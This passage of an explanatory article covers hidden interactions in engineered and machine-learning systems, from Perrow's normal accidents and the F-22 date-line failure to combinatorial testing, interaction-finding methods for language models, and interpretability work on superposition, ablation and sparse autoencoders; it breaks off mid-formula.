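# Hidden interactions in machine-learning systems and why they are hard to inspect and test

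## What hidden interactions are and how ordinary software is checked for them

A hidden interaction is an effect that appears only when several parts, inputs or conditions of a system act together, and that neither the system's designers nor its operators foresaw. The problem is older than machine learning and occurs in power stations, aircraft and software of every kind. It has drawn new attention as engineers build systems with components that learn their behaviour from data, because many of the usual ways of finding unwanted interactions depend on one person having written the rules and another being able to read them.

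In February 2007 the US Air Force sent F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment, from Hawaii to Okinawa. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, writes that eight of the jets suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line and were nearly lost. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Scharre relies on a television interview with a retired general, Don Shepperd, and Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprints the relevant part. Shepperd said that the navigation, the fuel systems and some of the communications failed at once, that the pilots could not reset them in the air, and that the jets followed their tankers back to Hawaii. Engineers traced the fault to a couple of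 lines of code and corrected it within 48 hours.

Other accounts are milder and leave the cause open. Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, the Air Force's own notice, mentions only a software issue affecting navigation. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* reports failures on six of the dozen jets in the air, which may be why the published counts differ. *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More* (Burnett and Cobbs, 2007) reports that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, called the date line a coincidence. When Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) appeared, neither the company nor the Air Force had explained the failure. The date line is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it. The spread of the fault is better documented. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reported repairs to roughly 87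 aircraft. Machines that run identical software share its flaws, so a fault found in one is probably present in the rest.

On Scharre's account this was an interaction in the strict sense. Two factors interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Write f(a, b) for some outcome, with 1 for a factor that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The interaction is then

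f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0),

which equals zero when each factor simply adds its own contribution. Crossing the date line does no harm to an aircraft with different software, and the same software does no harm over Virginia. The interaction order is the number of factors that must act together to produce the effect, here at least two. The word "hidden" adds something about people, namely that nobody responsible for the system expected the combination to matter.

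### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The usual terms for such failures come from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He wrote a paper for the President's Commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published his own analysis as *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to such accidents.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways, leading to sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists signs of it, including feedback loops, connections that several subsystems share, and instruments that give only indirect information. A chemical plant that uses waste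 heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex. Perrow calls an assembly line linear because a failure in the middle does not combine in a surprising way with a failure near the end.

Tightly coupled parts have no slack between them, so a change in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and the only possible substitutes are those the designers planned for. Perrow treats coupling and complexity as separate scales. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher is absent, another can take the class, and a bad decision can be put off or withdrawn. The kind of trouble Perrow describes needs both complexity and tight coupling, because complexity produces the unexpected combination and coupling spreads it.

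In Scharre's summary, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a leaking seal. Moisture from it got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but a valve on their line was closed when it should have been open, and a repair tag on the control panel covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept producing heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

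Scharre attributes part of that delay to a failed indicator light on the relief valve. Perrow's explanation is more instructive. He says the indicator showed only whether the control room had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed, so it misled the operators even though it worked as built. The operators also disbelieved accurate readings. When a spike in reactor pressure appeared and vanished, one later testified, "we kind of wrote it off at the time as possibly instrument malfunction". Perrow thinks that was reasonable, since several instruments really were malfunctioning. The operators also took a temperature to be 230 degrees when a delayed printout gave 285, and he suspects they misread the display because the higher figure did not fit what they believed was happening. No gauge directly measured the water level in the core. Fearing that one vessel would overfill,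 the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures in all, each of which the crew could easily have handled if it had happened alone.

His own evidence partly contradicts his conclusion that nobody could have foreseen the accident. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also throttled the water, though luckily the plant was at nine per cent of full power. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the dangerous sequence in a memo that reached the reactor's manufacturer eleven months before the accident. The interaction was hidden from the people in the control room, but it had already been found through analysis on paper.

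Dulac and colleagues correct Perrow's account of interacting failures by pointing out that components can also combine unsafely when all of them are working as intended. This is the normal case in software, because code does not wear out or leak. The computer carries out its instructions exactly, and those instructions produce a harmful result in a situation that their writers did not consider.

### How programmers check for interactions

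The main defence against hidden interactions is to divide the program into modules. Other parts of the program can reach a module only through its interface, which lists the module's inputs and outputs with their units and permitted ranges. Each module also has a specification, which states what it must do for each permitted input. If the interfaces are narrow and the specifications complete, an engineer can reason about one module at a time. In Perrow's terms, engineers use modular design to try to make a complex system linear.

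Several checks build on that division. In code review, a second programmer reads the code and compares it with the specification. A unit test runs one module alone on chosen inputs, and an integration test runs several modules together. Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right, such as a hand calculation, an older program, or an expert's judgement. Coverage is the share of some set that the tests have exercised. The set is usually the program's lines of code, but it can also be the possible combinations of settings or the conditions in which the system will operate.

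An invented example shows how code can pass these checks and still contain a fault. Suppose one module of a navigation program reports longitude, from −180 degrees in the west to +180 in the east, and a second module subtracts each reading from the next to find how far the aircraft has moved. A tester gives the second module −76.2 and then −76.4, and it correctly returns −0.2. Because the subtraction is a single line, this one test covers it completely. But when the aircraft flies west across the 180th meridian, the readings go from −179.9 to +179.9. The true movement is again −0.2 degrees, but the module returns 359.8. A reviewer who read either module alone might find nothing wrong, because the numbering is standard and subtraction works almost everywhere on the globe. An integration test would expose the fault only if somebody thought to simulate a flight across that meridian.

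Such failures, where nobody wrote the code that a situation needed, are common among the known cases. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Prokop, reviews 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Missing code accounted for 40 per cent, and traditional programming mistakes for only 16 per cent. In 85 per cent, the software kept running and produced wrong output, which is harder to notice than a crash. Prokop acknowledges that classifying the incidents involved judgement, and the collection contains only incidents with credible documentation. Still, the incidents show a real difficulty, since tests that follow the written requirements or exercise the existing code are not designed to find what is missing from both. Prokop uses the F-22 as an example, asking whether anyone would have written a requirement that calculations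 must allow for the date line, or whether a realistic test flight was more likely to reveal the problem.

Ordinary checks on conventional software are imperfect, but they still set a high standard for comparison. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even those best rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines. NASA did far better with the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines, but Scharre considers its process too laborious to work for much larger programs. Even so, Prokop's list includes the shuttle's first launch attempt, in 1981, which NASA called off when the onboard computers failed to synchronise.

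### How a learned component is made, and which checks it defeats

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour by training, a process of fitting to data, where a conventional part gets it from written rules. Most learned components today are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of small arithmetic units. In a common design each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative:

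y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. They start out as random numbers. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the wanted answer and computes the loss L, a number that grows with the size of the error. It then works out, for every parameter at once, which small change would reduce the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in that direction:

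θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L(θ) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this over a great many examples. People choose the layout of the network, the examples and the loss. Nobody chooses the parameters, and in many systems nobody changes them after training ends.

Interactions are part of how such a network works. A single unit with two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a constant of −1, gives 0 when either input is 1 alone and 1 when both are, so the formula for interaction given earlier yields 1. Without such units, a network could only add up the separate effects of its inputs, and it could not recognise a face, which depends on how thousands of pixels relate to one another. Training therefore produces enormous numbers of useful interactions without listing them, and an unwanted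 interaction arises from the same arithmetic.

Code review is affected most, because two networks with the same layout but quite different behaviour run on the same program. A reviewer can read that program, which does the multiplying and adding, but the networks differ in their parameters, which are a long table of numbers without comments or names. Line coverage also becomes nearly useless, because in a simple network of this kind a single test with almost any input runs every line. The network as a whole has an interface, but engineers have not defined any interfaces inside it, and a single parameter may affect any output. Developers usually turn to training when they cannot write a specification. They can set external limits, such as "never bank more than 30 degrees", but for "recognise a pedestrian" they have a collection of labelled pictures and no definition that covers every permitted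 input.

Testers can still run the component and check its answers, since this does not depend on where the behaviour came from, but the results are weaker evidence. When a person has written a rule, one test is evidence about all the inputs that the same lines of code handle in the same way, and testers can see in the code where that handling changes. A network has no such lines, so its successes on ordinary inputs may not help testers predict its errors. Scharre describes an experiment on image classifiers that generally identified objects about as well as people do. The experimenters found pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but that the networks labelled as animals or other objects with over 99.6 per cent confidence.

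### The UNIDIR argument of 2016

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), connected Perrow's theory to these features of machine learning. UNIDIR's catalogue credits the paper to a research programme rather than an individual, but the argument is closely linked to John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher who took part in the expert meeting behind it. In his April 2016 slides, *Unintentional risks*, Borrie asked how far autonomous weapons might behave in ways that their designers and operators did not intend. The paper is also about weapons, but little of its reasoning depends on the machine being armed.

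The UNIDIR paper starts from the premise that hidden interactions happen despite careful design and testing. They can form feedback loops that operators can only infer, not observe directly, and operators may not suspect a loop that is missing from their picture of the system. Three Mile Island is a good example of this, but the paper's other examples are weaker. It lists Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles among catastrophes that occurred despite careful planning, while Perrow holds that Chernobyl and Challenger were not true system accidents because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. UNIDIR also warns that backup equipment adds parts that can themselves interact. Dulac and colleagues describe a clear case from 1966 at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

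UNIDIR next argues that learned systems are especially exposed to hidden interactions, for several reasons. Even the people who run a trained network do not fully understand its logic, and in 2016 the techniques for examining that logic were crude. UNIDIR also says that a learned system's behaviour could not be formally proved, though researchers have since proved limited properties of some networks. Finally, it calls learned systems stochastic, meaning that chance affects them. This is true of most training, but many trained networks always give the same output for the same input and are unpredictable only on inputs that nobody has tried.

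The last of these grounds is that learned systems tend to be tightly coupled, since many applications consist of one large, opaque network. Perrow applied the term to plants and organisations, but extending it to networks is fair because a person usually has no chance to notice and stop an error between a network's input and its output. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, instead place the coupling between different algorithms that come to interact directly as AI spreads. The two accounts are compatible but call for different precautions.

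UNIDIR's remaining premise is that handing decisions to a machine can leave people less able to correct a small failure before it grows, and that it masks the interactions that cause such failures. Poor communication makes this worse. Operators who cannot stay in regular contact with a remote submersible or a stealthy drone may have to give it wide latitude, and interactions could then play out unobserved. The paper describes this as a possibility and reports no instance of it. Lack of contact lengthens the correction delay, the time between the start of a failure and the moment a person can stop or repair it, but does not by itself create a hidden interaction.

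UNIDIR therefore doubts how far designers can prevent hidden interactions by reading and altering an autonomous system's code, especially if the system optimises itself. It observes that many people had assumed the code would be open to designers in this way, and that this was a robust safeguard. The doubt is stronger for checks that require someone to read the rules than for checks that only require someone to run the machine.

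How much a hidden interaction matters in practice depends on where it arises. Inputs can occur in combinations that no tester tried. Inside a network, training can link behaviours that its developers thought were separate, through the parameters or the data. Components that each work properly can fail when engineers join them, as the two navigation modules did. Separate systems can also affect one another, as in the "flash crashes" that UNIDIR mentions, in which trading algorithms interacted in unintended ways and the speed of the transactions made the effects worse.

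## Combinations of inputs that tests miss

Inputs are the easiest place to study hidden interactions, because a tester can choose them freely. If every input to a program had its own separate effect, the output would be a sum,

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ),

where c is a constant and each g depends on one input alone. A tester could then learn how the program behaves by changing the inputs one at a time. An interaction is present when no such sum fits, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

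Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a program with a faulty line that runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. With 1 for a failure and 0 for correct operation, its behaviour looks like this:

| | Volume 300 or less | Volume above 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure 10 or more | 0 | 0 |
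| Pressure below 10 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the volume does nothing in the first row and causes a failure in the second. The earlier formula for interaction gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A tester who started from normal readings and changed one at a time would see only three passes. Similarly, a three-way interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the three separate effects and the extra effect of each pair.

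Parity is the extreme case. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If each of 20 inputs is equally likely to be 0 or 1, someone who knows 19 of them still has only an even chance of guessing the output, because the last input can flip it. Averaging the interaction between pairs of inputs doesn't reveal this dependence either. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot controllers that take images and instructions, measures the interaction between two inputs by averaging the two-factor formula over many settings of the others. For the parity of three inputs, the formula gives −2 when the third input is 0 and +2 when it is 1, so the average is zero.

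Parity at least changes the output so often that a tester would notice something odd. A failure that needs many conditions to coincide is easier to miss. Suppose a system has 20 yes/no conditions, which give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and it fails only when ten particular conditions all hold. The other ten can take any values, so 1,024 combinations fail, or one in every 1,024. If the tester picks combinations at random, the chance that 100 tests all pass is

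(1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91.

The tester therefore finishes the day without seeing a failure about nine times in ten. The tester would need to run about 710 tests for an even chance of seeing the failure at least once, and about 3,070 for a 95 per cent chance.

### How many factors real software failures need

In 1999, NIST began to study whether testers should worry about ten-way failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reviews the evidence. An early study examined 15 years of US recalls of medical devices. Of 342 recalls that involved software, only 109 had enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions behind the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97 per cent of these 109 failures, and the most complex needed four conditions. A second study examined bug reports for the Mozilla browser and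 the Apache web server and found no failure that needed more than six conditions. Some of those failures may have needed fewer than the study recorded, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary. The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a NASA data system.

Kuhn and colleagues collected these results with two later ones in their 2010 guide. Each figure is the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger with that many factors or fewer:

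| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

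The last row is weaker evidence than the others because researchers planted those faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* uses the term "interaction rule" for the pattern in which one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures need three or more. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, adds data from systems including the database program MySQL and the NeoKylin operating system, and still reports no failure that needed more than six factors.

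An obvious weakness of the rule is that the records contain only failures that somebody noticed and understood well enough to count the conditions. More than two-thirds of the medical recalls lacked enough detail to be included. A ten-way failure would be rare and hard to reproduce, so such records would tend to lack it. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* acknowledges that the data are not conclusive.

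Testers exploit the rule with covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of values for any t factors, where t is chosen in advance. Each test covers many combinations, so few tests are needed. Three on–off switches have eight settings, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include every pair of values for every two switches. With ten switches, 13 tests include every combination of values for any three, while testing every setting would take 1,024. Real systems also forbid some combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a system with 34 permitted configurations of operating system, browser, network and database, where nine configurations include every permitted pair. Across eight open-source projects, the study also found that the share of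 value combinations a set of tests covered was a valid predictor of how well the set detected faults.

For n factors with v values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, so it rises much faster with t, the size of the groups covered, than with n. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, an article with the same title as the later guide, report that 20 factors with five values each need 444 tests to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all groups of four. With 30 factors, covering all groups of four takes only 3,749 tests.

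The four tests for three switches can miss a failure that breaks the rule. Each test turns on an even number of switches, so a fault that appears whenever an odd number is on would occur in half of all settings but in none of the tests. A short list of tests also couldn't guarantee finding the ten-way failure in the earlier example, because ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 possible settings and a full ten-way array needs at least that many tests.

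Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also require that the factors have few distinct values, or values that testers can sort into a few equivalent groups, and that the behaviour not depend on complicated sequences of events. Testers also need an oracle, a way to determine the correct output for each test. Kuhn and colleagues could run 17,000 tests of the collision-avoidance software in a few minutes, but only after somebody had written a formal specification from which a program could compute the right answers.

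### Whether the rule holds for learned components

Learned components rarely have such a specification, and the best available explanation of the interaction rule does not apply to them. In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues counted the variables in 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, the points at which a program chooses what to do next. Of these, 74 per cent depended on a single variable and 98 per cent on three or fewer. They suggest that failures involving many variables may be rare because programmers seldom write conditions with many variables, but most of the failures in their data needed more factors than the branches did. A neural network has no branches of this kind, and each of its units may combine thousands of inputs.

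What counts as a factor is also less clear. A photograph has millions of pixels, which are useless as factors in a covering array. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* suggests combining surrounding conditions such as rain, lighting and pedestrians. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, add that accidents can involve several such conditions at once, and cite a case in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes other choices of factor. LV-CIT assembles pictures that contain every combination of a few labelled objects, and CIT4DNN varies the features in a compressed description of images that another network has learned. These methods help testers choose inputs, but they do not establish how many factors typically combine to make a network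 fail.

Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, come closer to measuring that. They alter a classifier's inputs in ways that shouldn't change the right answer, such as blurring a photograph, and record the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. Their main example combines contrast, scale and blur. Each has six levels, including "no change", so there are 6³ = 216 configurations. One leaves the images unaltered, 15 make a single change, 75 make two and 125 make all three.

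If the changes act independently, their success rates multiply. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time under one change and 80 per cent under another should be right 72 per cent of the time under both. A third change with a rate of 70 per cent should bring that down to 50.4 per cent. The researchers run the 90 tests with one or two changes, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two-way results differ from the predicted rates by more than chance would produce. If they don't, a tester can skip the three-way tests and multiply the individual success rates instead.

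That last step assumes that three changes are independent if every two of them are. Arif and colleagues say only that this is likely in realistic cases, and it can fail with the switches. Across the four settings 000, 011, 101 and 110, you can't predict one switch's position from another's, but you can work out any switch's position from the other two.

When the changes do interact, TestifAI fits a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to the one- and two-way results to predict the rest. The team tried it on five tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and pairs of written questions, with up to four changes at once. The aggregate error in predicted accuracy stayed below 7 per cent, and the method ran the network 60 to 80 per cent fewer times than full testing would. The error was largest, at almost 11 percentage points, on the most severe settings, which consisted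 entirely of three-way tests absent from the forest's training data. Adding a few three-way results to that data improved the predictions, and the team recommends this when a tester suspects higher-order effects.

For common kinds of damage to an input, average accuracy seems to follow mostly from low-order effects. But the experiments never combined more than four changes, so they could not have revealed a ten-way interaction. *TESTNAV* (2026) builds on TestifAI and aims to find severe failures on a limited budget, because running every configuration of a large model costs too much.

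An average over thousands of images also doesn't show which images fail. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) therefore tracked individual requests. They asked four models 1,500 questions about pictures and damaged the pictures in five ways and the wording in five ways, each at four strengths. Each question had one clean version, 40 versions with a single change, and 400 with a change to both picture and wording. Two people checked 300 damaged questions and judged that all of them were still readable and kept their meaning.

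One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in the clean version and in all 40 single-change versions. It failed only about 0.5 per cent of the joint tests on those questions, but the 1,111 failures were spread across 155 questions, so it failed at least one joint test on 29 per cent of the 540. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the share was 26 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL answered one question correctly, with "Black", when the picture was slightly blurred and again when a few characters in the question were wrong, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made at once.

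Testing both changes at full strength still missed failures. Even among questions that also passed all 25 full-strength combinations, 14 per cent for the older Qwen model and 11 per cent for the newer one failed at another setting. Part of the reason is that a stronger setting may alter different letters, so passing it does not guarantee passing a milder one. Random variation explains little of this. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90 per cent recurred, while fewer than 1 per cent of comparable passes failed when rerun.

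Covering arrays found only 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models. They used 25 tests per question, enough to include every pair of values if the type and strength of each change count as four factors. Starting with the strongest combinations found 65 to 68 per cent with the same number of tests. Using an order learned from the failures of other models found about 80 per cent, so old test results are the best guide of the three when they exist.

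These failures still fit the interaction rule, since four factors are enough to describe each damaging combination. But covering all groups of four would mean running all 400 joint tests on every question, and each failure also depends on the particular picture and question, which are not on the list of factors. Most of the reduction in testing is therefore lost. The models in the study had between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail at different rates.

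### Searching for interactions in language models

Other researchers start with one text and look for words in it that acted together. They mask some of the words, run the model again and record how the output changes. Methods that score each word separately have trouble with a sentence like "Her acting never fails to impress". They give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, although only the pair expresses positive feeling. Older methods that score groups of words must list every possible group, so they can handle only about 20 inputs.

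Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, raised that limit to about 1,000. They express the model's output as a sum of parities,

f(m) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|m ∩ T|,

where m is the set of words left unmasked, the sum runs over every possible group of words T, and |m ∩ T| is the number of unmasked words in the group. The number F(T) is the weight of that group, and a large weight means that the words in it matter together. Any function of the masks has such a form, so in principle it can represent interactions of every order.

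There are too many groups to measure them all, so SPEX relies on two regularities. Most weights are close to zero, and the large ones tend to belong to small groups. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. Each large weight then leaves a recognisable pattern in the results, which the program can decode to identify the words that produced it. For a text of 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five words, out of roughly 79 million possible groups. It reconstructed the model's output up to 20 per cent more accurately than methods that score words singly.

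SPEX can also help explain a model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

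*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. In 20 samples from two tasks, large interactions usually contained smaller ones, so if three words mattered together, the pairs among them generally did too. On average, removing one word from an important group left another important group more than 80 per cent of the time. Decision trees are good at capturing nested patterns like this, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model on masked texts and then reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 weights were enough to represent what the trees had learned.

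Later studies have taken up the approach. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that a small fraction of interactions in language models are strong and the vast majority are close to zero. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) applies stand-in models to two other ways of scoring groups. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tried SPEX on only a few datasets. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when many interactions are strong.

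The evidence for nesting is also somewhat circular. Butler and colleagues measured nesting in interactions that SPEX had already found, and SPEX searches for large weights on small groups. If ten words acted together as a pure parity, no smaller group among them would have any weight, so a tree that grows one split at a time would have nothing to guide it to the full group.

### Why a good average fit can hide a rare failure

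Both SPEX and ProxySPEX judge their success by a quantity called faithfulness, which compares the error of the simplified description with the overall variation in the model's output:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the output).

A value of 1 means a perfect match. Suppose that a model's answer is either 0 or 1, each about half the time across all masks, which makes the variance 1/4. Suppose also that a simple low-order rule predicts every answer correctly except when ten particular words are all present, in which case the answer flips. With random masks that happens once in 1,024 cases, so

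R² = 1 − (1/1,024) / (1/4) ≈ 0.996.

The description looks almost perfect, but it is wrong whenever the ten words occur together, including in the original, unmasked text that it was meant to explain.

Looking for large weights would not reveal the problem. If a function equals 1 when all ten words are present and 0 otherwise, its effect spreads evenly over 1,024 groups, each with a weight of only 1/1,024, positive or negative. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes the general point that the weights above a given order can change while all the weights up to that order stay the same. TestifAI's predictions have the same limit, since they can closely match average accuracy even when the model fails on every input in a small set.

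Such a failure may also occur at a very different rate in use than in testing. The figure of one in 1,024 depends on each condition holding half the time, independently of the others. If each held only one time in ten, all ten would coincide once in ten billion trials, and no realistic number of random tests would find the fault. But outdoor conditions are seldom independent. Darkness, rain, glare and a dirty lens often occur together on a winter road, so a combination that rarely comes up when testers vary the conditions separately could occur regularly in use.

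## What can be read from the inside of a trained network

If engineers could see inside a network which combinations of conditions change its behaviour, they would not have to wait for those combinations to occur in use. In one respect they are better placed than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no gauge for the water level in the core. Every weight is stored in a file, and a computer can record the output of every unit at every step. But no weight corresponds to a rule. An engineer could point to the subtraction in the invented navigation program and say what it was for, whereas a weight of 0.37 between two units may take part in nearly every answer a network gives and has no purpose of its own that anyone could check. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls training a "less interpretable process" than the earlier ways of building software.

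### Superposition

A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture or a mention of a particular person in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that some units in image classifiers come close to representing one feature each, but that this seems rare in large language models. In those models, a unit often responds to several unrelated things and each feature involves many units, an arrangement called distributed representation. A feature is then a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across the units. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap.

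Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features, A, B and C. It can use three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When several features are present, the layer holds the sum of their directions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two stored values by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

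| Features present | Stored values | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a feature appears alone, it is read back perfectly because the unwanted readings of −0.5 for the other two become zero, so testing the features one at a time would reveal no fault. When A and B appear together, each is read at half strength. When all three appear together, they cancel, and the layer's state is the same as if none were present. For the reading of A, the interaction between A and B is 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5.

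Training can produce this arrangement because most features are rare. If each of the three independently occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in about one input in 3,400. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and restore them, with a loss that rewarded storing a feature and penalised overlap. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

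A layer with thousands of units can hold a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so two features in a real network usually disturb each other much less than A and B do. The disturbance grows as a network packs in more features, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes it as the tradeoff for the extra capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that a network may need more units to compute a set of features than to store them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks carries over to real ones. If it does carry over, two features that no developer thought were related can disturb each other merely because they share units.

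### Ablation and self-repair

The most direct way to find out what a part of a network does is to remove it. In an ablation experiment, researchers run the network on a set of inputs with and without the part and record how the output changes. The part may be a unit, a whole layer, or an attention head, which is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. Setting the part's output to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often replace it with the part's output on a different input. The experiment gives a number for each part that measures its causal effect on the output, whereas observing the part would show only a correlation.

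Removing part of a network to learn its function gives misleading results when other parts make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined how language models recall facts and found that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, a technique that encourages such backups by switching off units at random during training.

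The same study describes the layers as relatively loosely coupled, because removing one layer affected only a few later layers. This qualifies UNIDIR's description of a network as one tightly coupled whole, at least in terms of how far a disturbance spreads.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the compensation for single attention heads. The final score of a possible next word includes a direct contribution from each head, so

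self-repair = (change in final score) − (change in direct contribution).

If a head directly adds 2 points to the right word's score, and removing the head lowers the final score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. In a test of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training text, many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair. It was imperfect, so an experimenter can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

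When one part can back up another, the two interact. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a right answer, and score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The interaction formula (the score with both heads, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither) gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Yet removing either head alone changes nothing, so both look useless. An unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that the removed part doesn't matter, whereas a changed answer shows that it does matter on that input. Removing parts in groups can expose backups, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

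### Sparse autoencoders

Ablation also needs a sensible choice of what to remove, and under superposition a single unit is a poor choice. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping features. They first record the values h in one layer over a great many inputs. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. In a common design the loss is

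‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

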